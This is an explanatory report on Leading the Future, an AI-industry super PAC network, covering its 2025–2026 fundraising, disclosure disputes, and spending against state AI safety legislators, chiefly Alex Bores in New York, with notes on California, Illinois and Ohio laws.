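# Leading the Future's state campaigns against AI bills, 2025–2026

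## What did Leading the Future announce, and how was it set up to spend?

Leading the Future (LTF) is a network of US political committees that campaigns for light regulation of artificial intelligence and for a single set of national AI rules instead of separate state laws. Most of its money comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network announced its launch in the last week of August 2025 and said it would start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Its lead committee, also called Leading the Future, collects the large donations and passes them on.

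### Some terms, and the law in 2025

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money for or against candidates. Unlike an ordinary political action committee, it may not give candidates money or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explained. Its spending is mostly on independent expenditures, which are ads, mailings and texts that openly urge people to elect or defeat a particular candidate and are made without coordinating with a campaign or party.

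A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may campaign on issues. Its ads can name a candidate and praise or attack that person's record on AI. The news outlet NOTUS reported that if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat," the group's only required public disclosure is a yearly tax filing, which must show the total it raised but need not name its donors.

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House passed a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that included a ten-year moratorium on states making their own AI regulations. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the moratorium, but the Senate killed it after opposition from both parties (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). Another attempt to limit state AI laws failed that year. State laws would therefore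 still bind the companies doing business in each state, and a single state legislator with a bill could matter as much to the industry as a member of Congress.

### The launch

Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reprinted the launch announcement on September 8. In it, Leading the Future (LTF) said that donors had already committed more than $100 million. It planned federal and state super PACs that would make independent expenditures in primaries and general elections. It also planned 501(c)(4) groups that would develop policy, publish scorecards on legislators, organize grassroots supporters and run rapid-response campaigns against what LTF called misinformation and "anti-innovation narratives."

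LTF described its targets broadly. It said it would fight any policy that held back innovation, helped China pull ahead in AI or slowed the spread of the technology's benefits, and would also oppose "those who support that agenda."

In the release, LTF named no bills or legislators and gave no budget for any state. It promised "targeted political and policy campaigns" in the four states in 2025 to find and promote friendly candidates, with a national operation to follow during 2026. It also did not mention preemption, and wrote only of an agenda "at the federal and state levels."

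Two political consultants, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run the network. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm with many Republican clients, and was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. He is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which served as the template for Leading the Future.

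### One rulebook or many

The two men argued against state laws more plainly when they told the Wall Street Journal at the launch that a "vast force" wanted to slow down AI, keep American workers from its benefits and "erect a patchwork of regulation." Developers offer the same model across the country, so if each state defines the risks differently or asks for different paperwork, they must satisfy every state's rules or build for the strictest. The industry says such rules could slow its work, and LTF's leaders link that delay to competition with China.

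Opponents dispute what would replace the state laws. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who wrote an AI safety law and became LTF's first target in a race for Congress, told NOTUS that LTF's backers want "unbridled control over the American workforce," as well as over schools, utility bills and the climate. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of a project that tracks industry money in elections, describes the federal framework LTF seeks as overriding stronger state rules on matters such as consumer protection and liability.

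The phrase "national framework" could mean two things. Congress could write federal safety rules and bar the states from adding to them, or it could bar the states and write no rules, which is roughly what the 2025 moratorium would have done. The patchwork argument supports the first course far better than the second, because a company troubled by conflicting duties needs one set of duties rather than none. A legislator could agree that fifty AI laws would be a nuisance and still refuse to give up a state's law before seeing the federal one. LTF's launch release did not include the text, or even an outline, of the federal law it would accept.

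### The Fairshake model

In the 2024 elections, Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars on behalf of the cryptocurrency industry. According to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, it built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted regulation the industry disliked, and spent on allies and potential allies in both parties. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic. Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors.

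This model is meant largely to influence politicians the group never spends against. A few expensive defeats warn other politicians, and a large bank balance keeps the warning credible, so the group may want its reserves noticed even when it doesn't spend them. Working in both parties also protects the industry whichever one wins. LTF copied this two-party arrangement, with one super PAC for Democratic races and another for Republican ones.

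Whether the method suits AI is less certain. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded Public First, the rival network that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and whose backers include the AI company Anthropic. Carson told NOTUS that AI is a general-purpose technology "that everyone has a view on," so money could not simply win over a complacent public. Carson was not neutral, but his point is fair, because few voters had strong feelings about crypto regulation in 2024, while many had them about data centers and jobs by 2026.

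### Where the money came from

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the lead committee's first report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), covers August 15 to December 31, 2025. The committee received $50,310,579, including $210,579 in bank interest. A company belonging to Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on August 22. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000 the same day, and the Brockmans gave $12.5 million each on September 12. The report also lists Andreessen and Horowitz at $12.5 million each, but those entries attribute the firm's $25 million to its two partners and are not additional contributions.

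The two partners gave another $25 million on February 11, 2026. By March 31 the lead committee had raised $75.54 million in total, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), a page of that publication's campaign finance tracker. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 directly to Think Big, the Democratic committee, and a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, gave $250,000 directly to American Mission, the Republican one.

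Some published totals are too high because they count the same dollars twice. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that presses for stricter campaign finance enforcement, put the donors' giving at over $125 million in a complaint to the FEC. It counted $50 million from the firm and another $50 million from the firm's founders, although the lead committee had recorded only $50 million from the two combined. Citation Needed gives $80.8 million for the whole network, which seems to include $5 million twice, once when the lead committee received it and again when Think Big did. Without double counting, outside donors had given the federal committees about $76 million.

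LTF had said the Brockmans would contribute $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and told the New York Times in February that the second half would arrive in the first quarter, but it did not. According to the Times, as recounted in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff in June that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that the super PAC had become a distraction for the company. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had stated publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. Brockman had always called the gift personal, but OpenAI employees criticized it as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. In July, some of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

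### Announced totals and recorded receipts

LTF consistently announced much more money than its filings showed. It announced more than $100 million at launch, then said at the end of January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still held $70 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the announced total exceeded $140 million by mid-April. The FEC reports for 2025 show about $51 million from outside donors across the three federal committees that existed then.

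Part of the difference is between money pledged and money received. At the end of 2025, LTF had yet to receive the second $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz or the second $25 million from the Brockmans. If LTF counted both, the $51 million would rise to roughly $101 million. The other $24 million or so would then have gone to groups that do not report to the FEC, such as the network's nonprofit. This is a reconstruction from published figures, but it is consistent with the cash balance, since the federal committees held about $50 million of the $70 million and the other $20 million was held outside them. If the $140 million also included the Brockmans' second gift, LTF never received $25 million of it.

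The lead committee had just over $51 million in the bank in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). This figure is also easy to confuse with the receipts for 2025, but the two are close only by coincidence. The $51 million was cash on hand after another quarter of giving and spending.

### Where the money went

The lead committee has bought no candidate ads. In 2025 it paid $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, both on December 15, and $500,000 to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), on October 9. NOTUS reported that last payment as $5 million, but the filing lists $500,000. The committee spent about $539,000 more on running costs, mostly consultants and lawyers, with $89,000 for a poll. By late April 2026 each of the two super PACs had received $10 million. In the second quarter the lead committee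 sent each another $10 million and kept $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

The structure has two other committees. American Mission Florida is a state committee active in Florida's race for governor, and as of April 2026 its only contributor was the lead committee. Building the Future, the newest committee, is a federal super PAC for candidates who favor data centers, and it did not begin advertising until mid-October. The figures below for Think Big come from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and those for Building the Future come from Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026).

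| Body | Purpose | Money received | Independent expenditures in federal races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead committee | Collects and passes on donations | $75.5 million by March 31, 2026 | None |
| Think Big | Democratic races | $25.0 million by October 14, 2026, of which $24.5 million came from the lead committee | $18.8 million |
| American Mission | Republican races | At least $20.25 million by June 30, 2026 | $16.3 million |
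| Building the Future | Candidates who favor data centers | None reported up to September 30, 2026 | $2.5 million |
| American Mission Florida | Race for state office | From the lead committee only, as of April 2026 | None; it reports to Florida |
| Build American AI | Advertising about legislation | $500,000 from the lead committee in 2025; other donors undisclosed | None listed |

The federal committees' spending adds up to about $37.6 million.

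Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described Build American AI in October 2025 as an offshoot that would advertise the industry's legislative program while the super PACs worked on elections. On November 24, Build American AI began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) quotes its executive director, Nathan Leamer, citing "broad public demand for congressional action." The campaign targeted Congress, not a bill in any of the four launch states. The $10 million figure is LTF's own, and outsiders can't check what was spent on the campaign because Build American AI has to publish only its yearly total.

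### What the public can see

How much of the spending the public can trace depends on which body handles the money. A federal super PAC must name its donors and list everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. But Building the Future started spending so late that its reports up to September 30 listed no donors, so voters who saw its ads in October could not look up who had paid for them. State committees file with their own state. Florida's database shows where American Mission Florida got its money and whom it paid, but FEC records do not include that spending. The only publicly visible donation to Build American AI is one that the lead committee reported making.

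Even the federal reports are incomplete, and Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about the gap in May 2026. By then Think Big had paid 96.8 percent of its spending, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid 94.4 percent, about $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both are Delaware companies formed on October 30, 2025, with addresses at mail centers in Nevada. Neither has a website or any known client outside the network. The payments supposedly covered polling, television ads, direct mail, text messages, consulting and even banking fees.

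Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge are shells, and that the super PACs must name the firms that did the work. The law is less settled than the group presents it in its complaint. Since 1983 the FEC has let a committee report only its main vendor, not the subcontractors, if the vendor is a separate business that bargains at arm's length and expects to have other clients. In later cases it required more detail where the vendor was an extension of the campaign or merely passed payments along. The facts about Lantern and Summit Ridge appear to count against the super PACs on each of these points. But three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint in an earlier case, on the view that a committee must name subcontractors only if the vendor merely passed payments along, and that dismissal is still being litigated.

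Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* speculates about the motive, suggesting that established firms may not want clients to know that the firms work against AI regulation or for both parties at once.

Even if the FEC agreed, it could not have acted quickly. By May 2026 it had gone more than a year without the four commissioners it needs to open an investigation or impose a penalty, NOTUS reported in an article on a related complaint. The payments continued, and by late October LTF had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarized. LTF did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

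## What happened in New York?

LTF spent most of its New York money on a federal race, trying to keep State Assembly member Alex Bores out of Congress because of his work in the state legislature. Bores had sponsored an AI safety law called the RAISE Act, and in October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for an open US House seat. Between December and the June 2026 primary, LTF's Democratic super PAC, Think Big, spent about $8.2 million against him, and he lost.

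### The RAISE Act

Bores drafted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, and Andrew Gounardes, a Democrat from Brooklyn, sponsored it in the State Senate. Bores revised the draft many times with contacts in the AI industry and dropped some of the provisions they disliked most, including outside audits, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a Politico article. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins in June 2025.

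The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered only the biggest developers. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A smaller model also counted if a developer used a frontier model to train it and spent more than $5 million on computing. The bill imposed duties on companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. It exempted universities doing academic research.

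The bill targeted "critical harm," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing its protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity and its testing, and naming the senior staff responsible. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, send it to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine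 how it behaves) or a failure of its controls, was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, the developer had to report it within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to change it. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she had first proposed replacing the whole text with the wording of a weaker California law, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. In her approval message, Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025).

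The text Hochul signed in December still had the old thresholds, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explained. Legislators made the agreed changes through a second bill, introduced on January 6, 2026. Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares the June bill with the final law. Its right-hand column also draws on MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* and, for the penalties, The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*.

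| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Safety and security protocol | Published framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general and the homeland security division | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
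| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The revenue test narrows the law. The June bill would have covered a young company that trained a very expensive model before earning much revenue. The law now exempts such a company from the main duties, though it must still publish a shorter transparency report before releasing a new frontier model.

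The changes also met part of LTF's objection to a patchwork of state laws. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, Morrison Foerster expected the closer match with California's law to ease compliance for large developers working in several states. Hochul and the legislature had agreed to the changes by the end of December, before most of LTF's spending against Bores.

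### The campaign against Bores

The seat was in New York's 12th Congressional District, which covers the middle of Manhattan. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, and the Democratic primary was likely to decide who replaced him because the district has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans.

LTF named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025, a month before Hochul signed his bill. LTF's leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI (Newsio, *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*, 2025). He was then one of many candidates and, according to Weigel's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025), far from the front. Bores used the attention, telling an audience in Washington the same day LTF named him that he simply forwarded its threats to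 his constituents.

Think Big's first ad, in December, was about AI regulation and warned that the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and lead to job losses in New York. It also linked Bores to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement some of whose members fear that AI could threaten humanity, and showed one of the movement's main funders, the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, in an orange jumpsuit. LTF's Josh Vlasto told Politico that Bores belonged to a "doomer" ecosystem. By contrast, Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that an ad LTF released in Texas at the same time praised a Republican candidate for Congress without mentioning AI directly.

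The December ad counted as spending on a congressional race, but it attacked a state bill that Hochul had not yet signed, so LTF may have wanted state officials to notice it too. The timing is weak evidence that the ad influenced her. The ad cost nearly $120,000, while large technology companies had spent millions lobbying, according to Gounardes's office in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

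In late January Think Big switched its advertising to immigration. Bores had worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data analytics contractor for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The new ad claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE." Think Big spent $326,000 on it, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). ICE raids were leading the news, and Vlasto said openly that LTF had picked the subject because it would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary.

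Bores sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the ad false and defamatory. He said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left Palantir because of it. His time there overlapped with the contract, and City & State noted that the controversy over it began well before he left. The attack was awkward for LTF because its backer Joe Lonsdale had co-founded Palantir. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale's money had gone to the Republican committee, not to Think Big.

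Think Big continued this line of attack. In February, it released another ad about Palantir, pointing out that the company's employees were donating to Bores. In June, during a commercial break in a televised debate, it ran an ad calling him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in that break were about Bores, and two of those supported him.

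Before the first ad ran, Bores told Politico that LTF would avoid AI in its ads because the public was on his side. The New Republic cites a June 2025 poll in which 84 percent of respondents supported his bill. Bores was wrong about the December ad but mostly right about later ones. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that other AI super PACs made similar choices. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, had collected more than 175 of their ads by August and found that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue.

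### What each side spent

Think Big had spent $1.2 million against Bores in 2026 when it filed its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) with the FEC on February 14. A few days later, Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the rival network Public First, entered the race with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In its first ad, the PAC told voters that "right-wing billionaires" thought they could buy the seat.

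Think Big outspent Jobs and Democracy for months. FEC filings from June 10 put Think Big's total for the year at $6.5 million and Jobs and Democracy's at $3.9 million. Jobs and Democracy then spent roughly $9 million more in the last two weeks and finished at about $13 million, while Think Big finished at about $8.2 million.

This late surge explains some of the conflicting figures for Public First. The New Republic's figure of $10 million, published as voters went to the polls, was probably already out of date. The $13 million that Jenkins gives is for Jobs and Democracy alone. Sledge's analysis of FEC records supports that figure. He found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, and subtracting Think Big's share leaves about $13.1 million.

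*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a higher figure, about $15 million. It does not break that number down, but the total probably includes Dream NYC, a smaller pro-Bores super PAC whose FEC filing shows $1.7 million in spending by June 11. The same person signed both committees' reports, and Dream NYC's spending would account for most of the gap.

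You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, also supported Bores. It had spent $1.9 million by early June, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. Jenkins puts the combined spending of three pro-Bores AI super PACs, apparently these two and Jobs and Democracy, at nearly $19 million. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supported by some OpenAI employees, added $285,000. AI groups therefore spent more than twice as much for Bores as LTF spent against him.

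Many news reports called the race a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic, which is only roughly right. None of LTF's reported money came from OpenAI itself. Anthropic gave millions to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the rival network, but Sledge reported that it gave on the condition that the money not go to elections. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) lists Public First's nonprofits as the source of nearly all of Jobs and Democracy's funds, so the public can't see who ultimately paid for most of its ads. LTF's complaint on primary day about "dark-money" support for Bores was reasonable, but the same complaint could be made about Build American AI.

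Besides the AI groups' spending, former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Micah Lasher, his former aide and another member of the State Assembly. Outside groups spent more than $39 million in total on the primary, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026).

### Why Bores lost

Lasher won on June 23, 2026, with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, got 11 percent, Nina Schwalbe 7 percent and George Conway 6 percent. These are election-night figures from City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026), with 98 percent of ballot scanners reporting.

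The industry gained very little on policy from Bores's defeat, although LTF could claim that it set out to defeat a sponsor of AI regulation and succeeded. The winner, Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backs a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* noted. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. If Think Big's ads did cause Bores to lose, the ones about Palantir probably contributed more than the one about AI, which was an early and cheap part of the campaign.

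A better argument for LTF's strategy is that it was trying to influence other legislators. Adam Billen of Encode AI, a group that favors AI safety rules, told Politico that LTF wanted to scare legislators elsewhere "into submission." If so, Lasher's views hardly matter, because the lesson is that whoever leads on AI regulation will suffer for it. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative in an informal group of about 20 state legislators who work on technology, said they were "all pretty nervous," but that the pressure had also made them want to help one another.

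A legislator who watched this race saw that sponsoring an AI bill could bring $8 million in attacks but also $19 million in support, which makes the lesson less frightening. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that Public First was also signaling that politicians who lead on regulation can count on its help. But he thought Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and had failed.

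LTF may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before LTF got involved and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin agreed with Bores on the issue, but NPR had also said before the vote that the ads, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Michigan Public, 2026).

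In the last quarter of 2025, Bores also received about $420,000 from people connected with AI safety groups and $364,000 from employees of major AI labs. Some of these donors would surely have given to him anyway because he wrote the RAISE Act, and a little-known candidate can rise from single digits in the polls just by campaigning. The super PAC money is more clearly a response to LTF's involvement. A spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy told The New Republic that the group had entered the race so that candidates who championed AI safeguards would not "have to stand alone."

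Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler, who had served in Congress for more than three decades, endorsed him in February, and Hochul also supported him. He was already ahead in one poll in mid-May, before Jobs and Democracy had spent a third of its eventual total and before Bloomberg's contribution became public. AI was also not a leading concern for most voters. It ranked 29th out of 39 issues in a national Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cites, although it had risen faster than any other issue.

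These local advantages could explain a four-point win without any help from LTF. But $8.2 million in attack ads could also have produced a margin that small, so nobody can rule out that they decided the race. It seems most likely that LTF's attention helped turn Bores into a serious contender, and that its ads then took back some of what he had gained. The vote totals can't show which effect was larger.

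LTF claimed little credit. When Axios asked about the result, Vlasto said only that LTF would continue to back candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that LTF knew it had not caused the defeat. But LTF may have held back because the winner also supported the RAISE Act, which would have made boasting awkward.

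### LTF's other activity in New York

There is no sign that LTF entered a race for state office in New York. By August 2026 it had endorsed 18 candidates for state legislatures, according to Jenkins, all of them Republicans and none in New York. Gounardes sponsored the same bill as Bores but was not running for Congress, and no reported LTF spending targeted him. Any such spending would appear in New York State Board of Elections records, not the FEC's, so the federal filings can't rule it out. Still, if LTF's main concern had been the New York legislature, Gounardes would have been an obvious target. Opposing Bores was sure to draw national press coverage and gave LTF a chance to keep a critic out of Congress.

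Think Big also supported three sitting New York Democrats in Congress. It spent $1.12 million for Ritchie Torres and $290,000 for Yvette Clarke, according to Citation Needed's New York page, and $985,500 for Joseph Morelle, according to Citation Needed's network totals. When LTF endorsed Torres in May, Axios' *Scoop* pointed out that he had said AI needed rules.

Together with the campaign against Bores, this brings LTF's known election spending in New York to about $10.6 million, all of it on US House races. Essentially all the money that LTF's federal committees spent opposing candidates nationwide went against Bores. Elsewhere, they paid for ads supporting candidates.

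## What did it do in California, Illinois and Ohio?

LTF spent much less in the other three states it named at its launch. Its federal committees are known to have spent about $4.0 million on five US House races there, all of it to support candidates. The table uses figures from Tech Influence Watch (the Citation Needed project's election tracker) and Transformer.

| State | Candidate | Committee | Amount | Result |
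|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Jimmy Panetta (D), 19th District | Think Big | $599,280 | Won in November |
| California | Jay Obernolte (R), 23rd District | American Mission | $400,130 | Won in November |
| Illinois | Jesse Jackson Jr. (D), 2nd District | Think Big | $1,430,036 | Lost the March primary |
| Illinois | Melissa Bean (D), 8th District | Think Big | $1,138,421 | Won the March primary |
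| Ohio | Emilia Sykes (D), 13th District | Think Big | $388,674 | Won in November |

### California

LTF had little time to influence California's main AI safety law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, about a month after LTF launched. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill.

SB 53 is the law that Hochul first wanted to copy in New York. It requires developers of the most powerful models to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 53's definitions and thresholds are part of a template that it shares with New York's amended law, and Illinois later followed that template closely.

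Tech Influence Watch lists no LTF committee on either side of Wiener's 2026 race for Congress in San Francisco's 11th District. He had seemed an obvious second target after LTF's attacks on Bores, since both were state legislators running for the US House who had written their states' frontier AI laws. The main outside spender was a super PAC called Abundant Future. It spent $888,000 in the primary against one of Wiener's rivals, Saikat Chakrabarti. In the general election it spent $2.0 million for Wiener and $1.8 million against Connie Chan, whom he defeated.

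Abundant Future got $3.5 million of its money from Public First Action, the main nonprofit in the network opposing LTF, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Transformer leaves that gift out of its total for AI spending in California, presumably because nobody can say how much of it went toward electing Wiener.

LTF may have stayed out because Wiener, a prominent state senator for years, looked harder to beat than Bores. Or LTF may have objected less to SB 53 than to the stricter bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Either way, a legislator could write a frontier AI law and run for Congress without facing LTF's ads, which weakens the warning that other legislators were supposed to take from the Bores race.

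LTF's own California money went to two sitting members of Congress, Obernolte and Panetta. In May, Fox News reported that LTF would spend $750,000 on House primaries in California and Washington State, including Obernolte's. LTF said it was supporting "proven legislative champions" on AI. Tech Influence Watch's combined figure of $748,664 for Panetta includes about $149,000 from Protect Progress, a cryptocurrency super PAC.

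LTF's endorsements did not always come with money. In April it endorsed two more California Democrats in Congress, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo, and The Tech Oversight Project (2026) called on both to disavow its support. Gomez lost his Los Angeles seat in November to another Democrat, Angela Gonzales-Torres. Super PACs that favor AI safeguards helped to defeat him by spending $712,000 against him and $300,000 for her, and Transformer lists no LTF spending in his defense. Those groups spent slightly more in this one district than LTF spent in all of California, where its money went to two incumbents who kept their seats.

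### Illinois

Illinois legislators began 2026 with several competing AI bills, which Transformer's *AI’s next big blue battleground* compared. The bills differed most on liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm.

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat and the Senate's president pro tempore, sponsored SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability if they followed fairly light safety protocols. The idea was very similar to one floated by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, though OpenAI did not answer Transformer's questions about the bill. State Senator Rachel Ventura took nearly the opposite approach in SB 3502, which would have opened developers to class action lawsuits. She deliberately made it broad, hoping that fear of lawsuits would make companies do more research before releasing products.

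Supporters of a liability shield can argue that it rewards companies for following the rules and spares them unpredictable lawsuits. But if the required protocols are weak, a company could follow them all, cause serious harm and still owe the victims nothing. In a February poll by Impact Research, nine in ten of the Illinois Democrats and independents surveyed opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Two groups that favor AI safety rules, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, paid for the poll, so the questions may have been worded in their favor.

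Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat from Buffalo Grove, did not take up the dispute over liability. His HB 4705, which the Secure AI Project supported, resembled the California and New York laws but added a child safety plan that outside auditors would check. Didech later carried a different bill, SB 315, through the House after Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored it in the Senate.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, into law on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). There is no sign that either liability bill became law.

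Like the laws it was modeled on, the Illinois law requires large developers to disclose their safety practices, and it gives employees confidential ways to report concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Didech said developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If the incident created an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would also have to tell a law enforcement or public safety agency.

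The main addition is a yearly independent audit of whether a developer is complying with the law. It applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same maximums as in New York.

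Illinois thus adopted the outside audits that Bores had dropped from his draft of the RAISE Act, though objections to them remained. The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* quotes Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, who argued that no US company was accredited to audit frontier models and that the bill did not make clear what auditors would measure. He also worried about smaller companies that adapt open-source models. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project answered that specialist firms already evaluate AI systems and that traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG could too. Kudon's point about standards is harder to answer, since even a competent auditor needs an agreed test to apply. The later start date gives the state and the auditors some time to settle on one.

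OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company ultimately wanted national standards but that, without federal action, laws like this one were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach." Her statement is awkward for LTF, whose second-largest funder is OpenAI's president. Similar laws in large states weaken the case for overriding them, though the audit requirement shows that states using the same template can still add new duties.

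Illinois also applied the patchwork argument to its own cities. SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state, so local governments can't write their own rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But Pritzker rejected the idea of waiting for Washington. Before signing the bill, he said many in federal government were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation," the Daily Herald reported.

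LTF's reported spending in Illinois went to the March 17 congressional primaries, almost four months before Pritzker signed SB 315. Tech Influence Watch's *Illinois* puts Think Big's total at $2,568,457, split between Jackson and Bean. Neither was a state legislator, and Think Big reported no spending against the sponsors of any AI bill. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) says that ads from the AI and crypto groups only occasionally mentioned their industries and mostly promised to fight President Trump and support liberal policies.

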